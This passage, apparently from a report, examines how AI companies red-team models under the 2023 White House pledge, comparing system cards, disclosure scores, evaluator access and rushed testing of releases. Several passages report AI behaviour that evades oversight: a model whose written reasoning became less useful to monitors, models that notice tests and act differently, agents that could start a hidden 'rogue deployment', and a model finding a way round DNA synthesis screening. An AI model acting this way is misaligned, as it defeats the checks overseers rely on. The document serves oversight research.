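Even detailed cards are hard to compare, because each company chooses its own tests and scoring methods. For an earlier generation of models, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's models blocked 96% of prompt injections in tool use, or 99.4% with additional safeguards. OpenAI reported a score of 0.86 on a test of whether its models put the system's instructions above the developer's when the two conflict. The companies measured different things, so these figures can't show whose models were better hardened for work as agents. VentureBeat acknowledged that the metrics and attacks differed but took the gap as a sign that Anthropic's were.

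The same problem can arise within one card. OpenAI's internal figure for Astra's resistance to prompt injection was 99.79%. If every attack had the same chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 15 tries would have about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once. Gray Swan, using a collection of 1,810 attacks, estimated that chance at 8.5%. The difference may simply reflect harder attacks or different tasks. Still, 8.5% is the more useful figure for someone deciding whether to let Astra read their email, because a determined attacker will try more than once. It is also much lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's 27.0%.

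The length of a system card is also a poor measure of red-teaming quality. VentureBeat counted 153 pages for Claude Opus 4.5 and 55 for GPT-5, but a company can fill pages with tests on which its model does well. Readers would learn more from a page on how long outside testers had, which version of the model they used and what they failed to finish.

### Findings that changed a release

Amazon writes that it revised its models during development in response to its outside testers. It gives no example of a fault that a tester found and Amazon fixed, so readers cannot tell whether the changes were substantial.

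OpenAI reports a much clearer effect. It rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity and strengthened the safeguards based on its own benchmarks and experts and on outside tests by Irregular. Irregular found that Astra could solve 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced tasks such as writing a working demonstration of an attack, and OpenAI initially limited fuller access to a group of testers. Because OpenAI combined several kinds of evidence, readers can't tell whether it would have made the same decision without Irregular's tests.

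OpenAI also released Astra despite finding that the model's written reasoning had become less useful to monitors, which UK AISI's tests supported. Astra could do much more without writing out its reasoning, and had more control over what it did write. OpenAI argued that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions, and extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. It also promised not to accept further declines in the usefulness of written reasoning beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned. It did not specify the limit, so outsiders cannot check whether a later model crosses it.

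Anthropic made Opus 5.5's protection against jailbreaks temporarily stricter because of the model's capabilities. The filters also block some harmless requests from ordinary users, and Anthropic says it is working to reduce these errors. It applied the same expanded biology safeguards as for its Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models. The outside findings on AI research agreed with Anthropic's own, so it had no new reason to change its plans.

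All three companies describe responses that allowed a release, which the pledge permits. System cards are probably a biased sample of red-teaming results, because a company that abandons a model after alarming tests may never publish a card for it.

### The 2024 replies and the tracking pages

In July 2024, a year after the White House announcement, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done to keep their commitments, and six replied. The Benton Institute's summary of the resulting article, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, describes "welcome progress, with big caveats". The companies were doing more red-teaming and more work on watermarks for AI-generated content, but it was unclear what the commitments had changed and whether the companies would have taken these steps anyway.

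That doubt also applies to more recent reports. Amazon's phrase "in accordance with" ties its outside testing to the pledge but doesn't establish that Amazon would have skipped the testing otherwise. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 before the pledge existed. There would be better evidence of an effect if a company had started using outside testers soon after signing and documented that the pledge was the reason.

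A company's word is fairly good evidence that a test took place, especially when it names the testers. Deloitte and Carnegie Mellon could contradict Amazon if it had invented their work, and the embarrassment would far outweigh any benefit. Unflattering results are also more believable than flattering ones, since a company has little reason to make them up. For instance, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without its usual additional safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

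These reports don't establish whether the testing was thorough. A company can describe a test truthfully and still omit that the testers ran short of time, didn't get tools they asked for or left questions unexamined. It also decides which bad results to include. Amazon reports using 9,700 prompts, which could be 9,700 very different attacks or a few hundred ideas with small changes in wording. Researchers who score these documents can reward a company for disclosing more, but they can't inspect the tests. When a card is late or never published, they don't have even the company's account of the testing.

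Some companies also described their progress on the commitments on their websites, which made it easier to hold them to specific promises. Amazon published a page about its commitments in 2023 and cited it in the Nova report the following year. But companies can change their web pages at any time. References to the commitments disappeared from Anthropic's site in early 2025, and readers could have missed the edit or mistaken it for a change of policy.

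OpenAI handled changes to the Astra card more openly, listing them with dates and reasons in a log at the top. On 9 September 2026 it expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests and removed a chart that it thought was causing confusion. On 22 September it corrected some of the model's health scores after finding a mistake in how it had run the tests. Readers would need a saved copy of the card to see the removed chart.

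## What scoring the companies' public documents found

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on the same 30 yes-or-no indicators, three of which concern red-teaming. The shared criteria make the companies easier to compare than their own reports do. The scores are based on what each company had published by 31 December 2024.

The researchers accepted only documents that the companies had released themselves, such as technical reports, model cards and blog posts. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled its own score by deciding what to publish. After collecting the main documents by hand, they used the AI search engine Perplexity to look for more on each company and indicator, and checked the pages it found. Two scorers worked independently and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, which all four authors then discussed and settled.

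Where an indicator concerned a particular model, the researchers used the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Amazon's Nova. For Google they used Gemini 1.0, which was a year old at the cut-off. Palantir mostly doesn't build models, so they scored its AI platform instead.

### The three indicators and the scores

To earn the first point, a company had to describe red-teaming by its own staff, distinguish it from any outside work, and show that it covered at least misuse, societal risks and national security. The second required an organised exercise devoted to external red-teaming, with a description of what the outside team did, and bug bounties did not count. For the third, the company's red-teaming had to cover every risk area the pledge lists, including self-replication and the effects of tool use.

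The first indicator is stricter than the pledge, whose heading mentions misuse, societal risks and national security only as examples. The second is more lenient in one respect, because a company could pass it with a single exercise, while the pledge calls for a regime covering all major releases.

| Companies | Internal | External | All listed risks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |
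| Google, Meta, Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Cohere, Scale AI, Stability AI | No | Yes | No | 33% |
| Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce | No | No | No | 0% |

The companies averaged 35% on red-teaming. They did much better on marking AI-generated content (92%), partly because those that make no images or sound got the points automatically, and worse on protecting model weights (17%). The seven companies that signed in July earned 12 of their 21 possible red-teaming points, compared with 5 of 24 for the eight that signed in September. Apple earned none, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

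A separate indicator, under the commitment on public reports, measured whether companies had published the results of adversarial testing. Only Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI got this point. IBM got it even though it scored 0% on red-teaming. Google described three kinds of external testing of Gemini without giving results, and Meta described its methods for Llama 3.3 but not the results.

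### Scores that could have gone the other way

Eight companies earned the point for external red-teaming and only seven for internal red-teaming, which is surprising because testing by a company's own staff is easier to arrange. The reason is that Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned their external points solely for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023.

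Those four companies signed the commitments a month after the event. Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI released the flagship models in the study in 2024, so nobody at the event could have tested them. Taking part shows some willingness to let outsiders attack a model, but it is weak evidence that a company routinely tests its major releases. IBM had an outside company red-team its Granite models but got no point because it had not explained how the work was done. Inflection, which had commissioned outside experts, got no point for the same reason.

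Amazon's score may be too low. Wang and colleagues found "no relevant evidence" of external red-teaming at the company, but under another indicator they cited Amazon's technical report on Nova and noted that Amazon reports using it. If the 2024 edition of that report already described the four outside testers, Amazon probably deserved the point. Some of the other evidence behind Amazon's red-teaming scores concerns Titan, an older model.

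Anthropic's perfect score is also open to question. Wang and colleagues did not give Amazon or Meta the coverage point because they found no evidence that either had tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use. Google missed the point only because of tool use. But in explaining why Anthropic earned it, they mention only national security, weapons, and trust and safety. Elsewhere they credit Anthropic with reporting evaluations of autonomous replication, which partly fills the gap, but they cite nothing on tool use. OpenAI's point is better supported because they found that its o1 system card covered all the areas.

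The preprint is inconsistent about Salesforce. Its charts show 0% on red-teaming, but its table for the company shows both the internal and the external point, based on 19 internal exercises and two external ones. The table doesn't include which risks those exercises covered or what the outsiders did, so a strict reading of the criteria would support the 0% score.

The version that Wang and colleagues published at a conference on AI ethics does not settle the matter because it gives no red-teaming scores by company, though it confirms that only Anthropic and OpenAI met the coverage indicator. It gives Salesforce an overall score of 15 out of 30 points, or 50%, whereas the preprint's chart adds up to 14 and its table to 16.

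Other overall figures changed too. The average in the abstract rose from 52% to 54%, while Microsoft fell from 83.3% to 73.3%, Anthropic from 83.3% to 80.0% and Google from 80.0% to 76.7%. These three companies' new totals match the chart of individual scores already in the preprint, so the changes seem to correct mistakes in the text rather than reflect new judgments about the companies.

The general finding that most signatories had published little about their red-teaming is much more secure than any one company's score. Without Anthropic's coverage point and the four points that rest on the DEF CON event, the average for red-teaming falls to 25%. If Amazon gets its external point and Salesforce gets two, and the other scores stay as they are, the average rises to 42%. Either way, at least nine of the 16 companies have fewer than half the points.

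### How Adobe scored zero

Adobe had published an account of testing Firefly, its image generator. Wang and colleagues accepted that Adobe's staff had red-teamed Firefly and run penetration tests, but could not tell which risks the staff had looked for. They therefore could not confirm that the work covered misuse, societal risks and national security, and did not give Adobe the point for internal red-teaming. Adobe's bug bounty did not earn it the point for external red-teaming either. The researchers also found no evidence that the listed risks were covered, so Adobe scored 0%.

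Adobe might have earned the first point by publishing one sentence that named the risks it had tested for, without changing its testing. The criterion also suits a general-purpose chatbot better than an image generator, which poses fewer risks to national security.

Most of the other companies at 0% scored zero for similar reasons. Apple described manual and automated red-teaming by people inside and outside the company, but not the risks they looked for. IBM had recruited staff volunteers as red-teamers. Inflection had an internal safety team that "pressure tests" its models, and wrote that it was expanding its work on weapons risks. Including Salesforce, five of the six companies at 0% had described some form of red-teaming. The sixth, Palantir, had no evidence on any of the three indicators.

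Some of the companies that scored 33% may have done more than their scores suggest. Stability AI's model card for Stable Diffusion describes red-teaming, but the company did not get the point for internal red-teaming because it did not distinguish its own staff's work from that of outsiders. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Scale AI red-teams other developers' models before release, but they found no description of internal red-teaming on its own product, Donovan.

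### What a missing record shows

Wang and colleagues note that a zero means they did not find enough public evidence, not that a company did no testing. They also acknowledge that their search may have missed some documents, because companies remove them from their websites or bury them several layers deep.

They add that, apart from commitment 6 on public reports, the companies never promised to publish this kind of information. That is not quite right for red-teaming, because the pledge itself includes a promise to disclose red-teaming and safety procedures in transparency reports. A company can keep its promise to guard model weights without disclosing how, but if it red-teams a model within the pledge's scope and never describes the procedure, it has broken part of the pledge even if the testing was excellent.

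This makes some, but not all, of the zeros more serious than Wang and colleagues suggest. Apple disclosed a procedure in too little detail to earn a point, but the pledge sets no minimum length for the disclosure. Palantir disclosed nothing, but the duty applies only to new models within scope, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, Palantir was not developing frontier models. They gave Palantir full marks on watermarking because that commitment did not apply to its products, but made no such allowance on red-teaming.

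Cohere appears to be the clearest case of a company not keeping the pledge, even though it scored 33%. It develops its own models and released Command R+ after signing, but Wang and colleagues found no description of internal red-teaming. Its only point for external red-teaming came from the DEF CON event. Unless they missed a document or Command R+ fell outside the pledge's scope, Cohere had not disclosed the procedures it promised to disclose. The lack of disclosure doesn't show whether Cohere had tested the model.

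A company's silence about testing is still weak evidence that it did little. A company that has paid weapons specialists to examine its model has an obvious reason to tell customers and regulators. The details that would have earned the missing points were also mostly harmless to publish, such as which risks the testers looked for and whether they were employees. Contracts may prevent a company from naming its testers, but naming the risks would help an attacker very little. The evidence is stronger for a company that publishes long technical reports on everything else than for one that publishes almost nothing.

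The indicators do not measure how many hours testers worked, what access they had or whether the company fixed the problems they found. Three days of prompting by two consultants could therefore earn the same point for external red-teaming as months of work by a large team.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require a public report, for example six months after signing, on what each company did to meet every promise. If the White House had asked for one in 2023, failing to publish it would have been a clear breach, and readers would not have had to guess why a company had said nothing.

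### Safety frameworks as promises

Most of the documents in that study describe what companies had already done, whereas a safety framework sets out how a company will identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks that 12 companies had published following the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Eight of the 12 had also signed the White House commitments.

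The researchers, from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%, and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". One researcher initially scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

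One part of the assessment covers open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for risks that nobody has yet identified. Such testing could catch risks outside the pledge's five areas. All 12 companies scored between 0% and 10% on this part. Amazon indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and Nvidia indicated that it might test for "emerging risks", but no company committed to a process for finding them. No company scored above 10% for using red-teaming results to revise its account of how its models could cause harm.

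The frameworks were also weak on outside testing. Every company scored 0% on promising not to interfere with external evaluators' findings. The pledge doesn't settle who controls publication of those findings, and none of the frameworks did either. Only OpenAI and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, described a process for having outsiders verify that safeguards against misuse are good enough. Both scored 25% because they left themselves free to decide whether to use it.

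The table sets the two studies side by side for the eight companies that appear in both.

| Company | Red-teaming, public record to the end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework overall (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 100% | 33% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Google | 67% | 20% |
| Nvidia | 67% | 16% |
| Amazon | 33% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 33% | 18% |
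| Cohere | 33% | 8% |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead in both columns. This only modestly supports the idea that they test most thoroughly, because both studies reward companies for detailed documents. The percentages in the last column look low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately used an ambitious standard. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score only 54%. Some scores are also out of date. Anthropic's is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

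A company's ranking can depend on which documents are scored. Meta scored slightly higher than Google in this study, but AI Lab Watch, a website that rates AI companies on safety, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they counted only commitments in the frameworks, where Meta's wording was often firmer, while other raters also considered safety research and model cards.

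A company may also do more or less than its framework promises. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in research it published in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues did not count such work unless it also appeared in the current framework, because the company might have stopped doing it. xAI, which did not sign the White House commitments, promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues conclude that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell whether a company does more or less than it promises.

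## What outside testers say about time, access and independence

Some outside testers now publish how many days they had with a model and what they had to leave out. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra's biology abilities before OpenAI released the model in September 2026, then filled in a disclosure under AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard. NPR reports that OpenAI had agreed to an evaluation period of five business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and received only four business days, or six calendar days. According to the disclosure, an independent evaluation under AEF-1 often needs at least 20 business days, five times what SecureBio got.

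OpenAI published SecureBio's scores in Astra's system card without giving the length of the test alongside the scores. The short test casts little doubt on Astra's record virology score, because extra time tends to bring out more of a model's ability. But it weakens any conclusion that Astra could not do something, and nobody knows what SecureBio would have found in the part of the testing it dropped.

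### Days before a launch, weeks at other times

Dave Kasten is head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do. He told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release, and he expects the shortage of time to get worse. Evaluators may need some of those days to prepare, which would leave less time for testing.

METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5, Apollo Research had three days with Astra, and UK AISI had "limited" time for its monitoring tests. Developers have a reason to hurry, because they earn nothing from customers on a finished model until customers can use it.

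Evaluators have had more time and information when no launch was pending. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the first Frontier Risk Report, for which METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and private information on how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. The pledge covers only public releases, so a company could keep it without letting any outsider look for this danger.

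METR also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, estimating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a post on a small AI news site, METR held about 15 interviews and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. That is roughly 27 weeks of work for one person. This work would not count as red-teaming under the pledge, because METR was studying the company's progress and not attacking a model.

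### The model that testers receive

ARC Evals tested only early versions of GPT-4. SecureBio tested a version closer to the released model when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes testing a "representative launch candidate". On three of four knowledge benchmarks, the candidate scored higher than any model SecureBio had previously tested. It also did well at longer tasks, such as reproducing published AI tools for biology. OpenAI could still have changed it before release, but a representative candidate is a much better guide to the released model than a version from months earlier.

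SecureBio also received a "railfree" variant of GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual safeguards, and tested whether it could help someone get past DNA synthesis screening, the checks meant to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic material. The variant did better than any model SecureBio had tested before and identified a way to evade certain screening systems, though SecureBio thought a malicious person would find the method inconvenient in practice. If SecureBio had tested only a version that refused such requests, it might have learned that the refusals worked but not what the model could do without them.

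Refusals can also distort ordinary scores. In another assessment, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two biology tests, but did better on the questions they answered. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 40 right. It scores 30% if the tester counts refusals as failures, and 75% if the tester ignores them. The second score may also be misleading, because the refused questions could be harder or easier than the rest. With a version that doesn't refuse, the tester gets answers to all 100 questions.

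Testers also want to read a model's written reasoning, which can show whether the model failed at a task or chose not to try. Apollo could read the reasoning of one version of Astra, which presumably helped Apollo work out how often the model suspected it was being tested. Without that reasoning, Apollo might have been too reassured by Astra's low rates of misconduct. The reasoning is still imperfect evidence, because Astra could also do a lot without writing out its reasoning.

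### Who decides what testers publish

A tester who can publish without the developer's approval can disagree with the developer in public. METR did this in November 2026, after reading a private version of Anthropic's August report on the risks of its models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company with a veto would have had a strong reason to keep the second judgment out of the public version.

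In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access much like an employee's. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and the use of internal systems, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access.

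| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public | None |
| Third | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio's place in the first tier is in tension with its own rules, under which it normally publishes an independent report or statement alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. The rules may not strictly apply, because SecureBio is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's risk report rather than testing a model. SecureBio published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after this one. Reuters had reported days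 earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets.

Even in the third tier, METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, usually, the design of the models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, explains that Anthropic is worried about leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. METR has agreed to keep the team separate, so that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team learns. The worry is reasonable, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

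Redactions can leave the public with a conclusion and little of the evidence behind it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), based on the 11 weeks at the company, opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

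It could also publish some figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the assessment's finding that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny, other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

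Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. This is a serious argument for secrecy, but the drawback is large because METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have more reason to see evidence when it is ambiguous, and here they have to rely on METR's judgement.

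### Ties between testers and companies

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments and says that donations fund its work. But AI companies give it free use of their models, and METR disclosed in one report that this benefit and its access to unreleased models give it an incentive to keep relations with the companies "cordial". NPR also reports that METR works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some staff of AI companies, and that some people directly involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills it needs against possible bias.

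Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR's disclosures do not prove bias, and its public disagreement over the warning threshold is some evidence against bias. But this is only one disagreement, and METR had already agreed that the overall risk was low.

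Accenture, the consulting company that Anthropic chose in September 2026 as its first embedded evaluator, has a more direct financial interest. Its AI business, Faculty, will red-team Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work directly because the work is urgent, but thinks governments or a common pool should eventually fund it.

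The companies also do other business together. Anthropic (2025) announced the previous December that it and Accenture were forming a joint business group to help large organisations adopt its Claude models, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Accenture therefore stands to gain when companies trust Claude, and its evaluators could damage that trust by reporting something alarming. When NPR asked about the potential conflict, Anthropic did not respond and Accenture referred to the two companies' press releases, which did not address the issue.

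Anthropic considers Accenture's commercial experience an advantage because it shows how businesses use AI. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that the arrangement is not exclusive and that Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once. Having several evaluators could help if the others are more independent than Accenture and see the same evidence. In September, Anthropic said the embedded specialists would have access comparable to an employee's. A month later, it said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

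The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, whose signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, appeared on the day Anthropic announced the partnership. Accenture seems to fail the letter's condition against significant other commercial business, given its joint business group with Anthropic and 30,000 trained staff.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that testing is rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He wants laws that require third-party evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. SecureBio had four days with Astra, and OpenAI could release the model on schedule whether or not SecureBio had finished, which supports his account.

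"All" is an exaggeration. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open as they went on, and METR secured the right to publish without a veto. METR is well known, so a company that wants credit for outside scrutiny has a reason to meet some of its conditions. A smaller organisation would have much less to bargain with. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR describing its earlier tests as informal pilots and saying that outside evaluators should have formal arrangements and commitments on access.

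People often respond to worries about independence by saying that few people have both the necessary skills and no ties to AI companies. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that the whole field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the expertise will probably have crossed paths. Excluding everyone who has a friend or former colleague at an AI company might leave independent evaluators who are easy to fool.

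That reply is a much better defense of METR than of Accenture. A shortage of specialists explains why an evaluator's staff know people at the companies, but it doesn't explain why the evaluator's parent company should also sell services built on the model. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, pointed out that academics, civil society and government agencies can evaluate models too.

### Government testers

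Government testers have no commercial stake in the developer's product, and they can handle classified information about weapons. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their models before and after release. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes how the institute and its British counterpart, now UK AISI, used this access to test an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

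The institutes tested the model's abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software. The model completed 90% of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level. The institutes also found that jailbreaks could get it to give answers its safeguards should have blocked, and they published that finding.

CAISI may no longer be free to do the same. Miller (2026) reported in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models. The outlet covers investment news, so the report deserves some caution. If the report is right, CAISI's tests could still influence companies and officials, but the public would again depend on what the developers chose to disclose. UK AISI has continued to publish its own results, including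 some for Astra.

UK AISI tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. The US agreements and the pledge behind them are voluntary, so government testers cannot insist on access if a company changes its mind. They also face the time pressure of a launch, as UK AISI did when it had limited time to work on Astra's monitoring.

Governments rely on some of the same small organisations as the companies do. SecureBio won a three-year European Commission contract to develop tests of biological threats, after an award from CAISI (SecureBio, 2026). Its partners include Nemesys Insights, which had tested Amazon's Nova models for radiological and nuclear risks. Because they share testers, governments may miss the same risks as the companies. But public contracts give these organisations income independent of AI developers, so they can more easily turn down a company's terms.

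### Models that notice the test

More time and better access would not solve every problem, because models increasingly notice that someone is testing them. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warned in an open statement that developers are losing the ability to study how models act when they think nobody is watching or controlling them. OpenAI lists awareness of testing among the limits on what its tests of Astra's alignment show.

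A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, or worse because it thinks that the targets are fake and that an attack will hurt nobody. This is why UK AISI could not say how much Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation had affected its attacks on forbidden targets.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to generalize results much beyond the specific settings of a test. Reuel thinks researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even simple AI systems well. She expects evaluation to get harder as researchers move from a single model to a system with tools, and then to several systems working together, because each step adds new sources of variation.

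The tests are still useful despite both doubts. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal, which he calls really good news. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, finds it hard to say at any given time whether evaluations are sufficient, but still counts their results among the industry's best evidence on safety. He has a professional interest in that view, but it is easy to defend for dangerous abilities, because a tester who sees a model complete an attack has learned that it can do so, whether or not the model detected the test. Good behaviour over a few days of testing is much weaker evidence of how a model will behave with millions of users.

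## What reports on particular releases show

Much of what the public knows about rushed, missing or late safety work comes from journalists and the employees who talk to them. One well-sourced report can establish that a company cut a test short or skipped a listed risk, but not how common such failures are, because people don't leak stories about releases that went to plan. Reporters also follow OpenAI and Google much more closely than Salesforce or Cohere, so although the best-known cases involve five of the 16 signatories, that doesn't show that the other 11 test more carefully.

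### GPT-4o and the one-week test

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, sound and images, in May 2024, ten months after making the pledge. A Washington Post investigation, carried by the Sun Journal, found that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. The tests were the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a policy for checking new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry so that OpenAI could keep its launch date. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

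A member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the evaluations took one week. He called the timing "squeezed" but said the week was enough to complete the tests. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, denied that the company had cut corners. She said it had done extensive internal and external testing to comply with the White House commitments, and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

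The team held dry runs in the weeks before the one-week testing period and had human evaluators in several cities ready to start, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, company leaders had also agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the evaluations found anything alarming. The results could therefore change which version was released, which the pledge doesn't require. But the plan could work only if someone recognised a problem in time, and the team had warned the advisers who review its results that they would have little time to spot one.

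The pledge's only words on the depth of testing are "detailed" and "significant attention", and neither sets a minimum number of days. OpenAI did the tests before the launch, as the White House fact sheet promised. It also interprets its own duty as testing before release. In a 2024 safety update, it wrote that it evaluates models "before release, internally and externally", in line with its framework and voluntary commitments. This largely settles whether OpenAI must test before release, but not how much testing is enough. A White House spokeswoman told the Post that President Biden expected companies to meet their commitments on independent testing. Her published statement doesn't address whether one week was enough.

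William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February, said he had noticed a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the dangers of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". These remarks suggest the problem went beyond one model, but they are the impressions of former employees, and Saunders left before the GPT-4o tests.

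### Six months for GPT-4, days for later models

Held told the Post that OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future. Less than a year later, in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the time had shrunk. According to Investing.com's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days for their evaluations. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) adds that OpenAI used to allow months.

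City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week with newer models. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," said one current tester. Some OpenAI researchers also said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as its models helping people make biological weapons.

The six-month figure is consistent with OpenAI's account that it began recruiting experts in August 2022 and released GPT-4 in March 2023. Some of the reduction in testing time may be harmless, because testers in 2022 had to work out what to look for, whereas by 2025 they could rerun existing tests and automate many of them. But a biologist probing a model by hand doesn't work much faster than in 2022. The claim about biological weapons is more serious than the one about time, and seems to come from fewer people.

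When a reporter asked about the story, OpenAI pointed to its updated Preparedness Framework. A framework describes the tests that a company intends to run, so it doesn't show whether staff had time to run them well. Outside testers provided better evidence in 2026, when they began to publish their own figures. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that short schedules were not limited to spring 2025.

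Going from six months to less than a week is a cut of more than 95%. A signatory could make that cut without clearly breaking any clause of the pledge, as long as it gave all five risk areas some attention it could call significant.

### Self-replication at Meta and Microsoft

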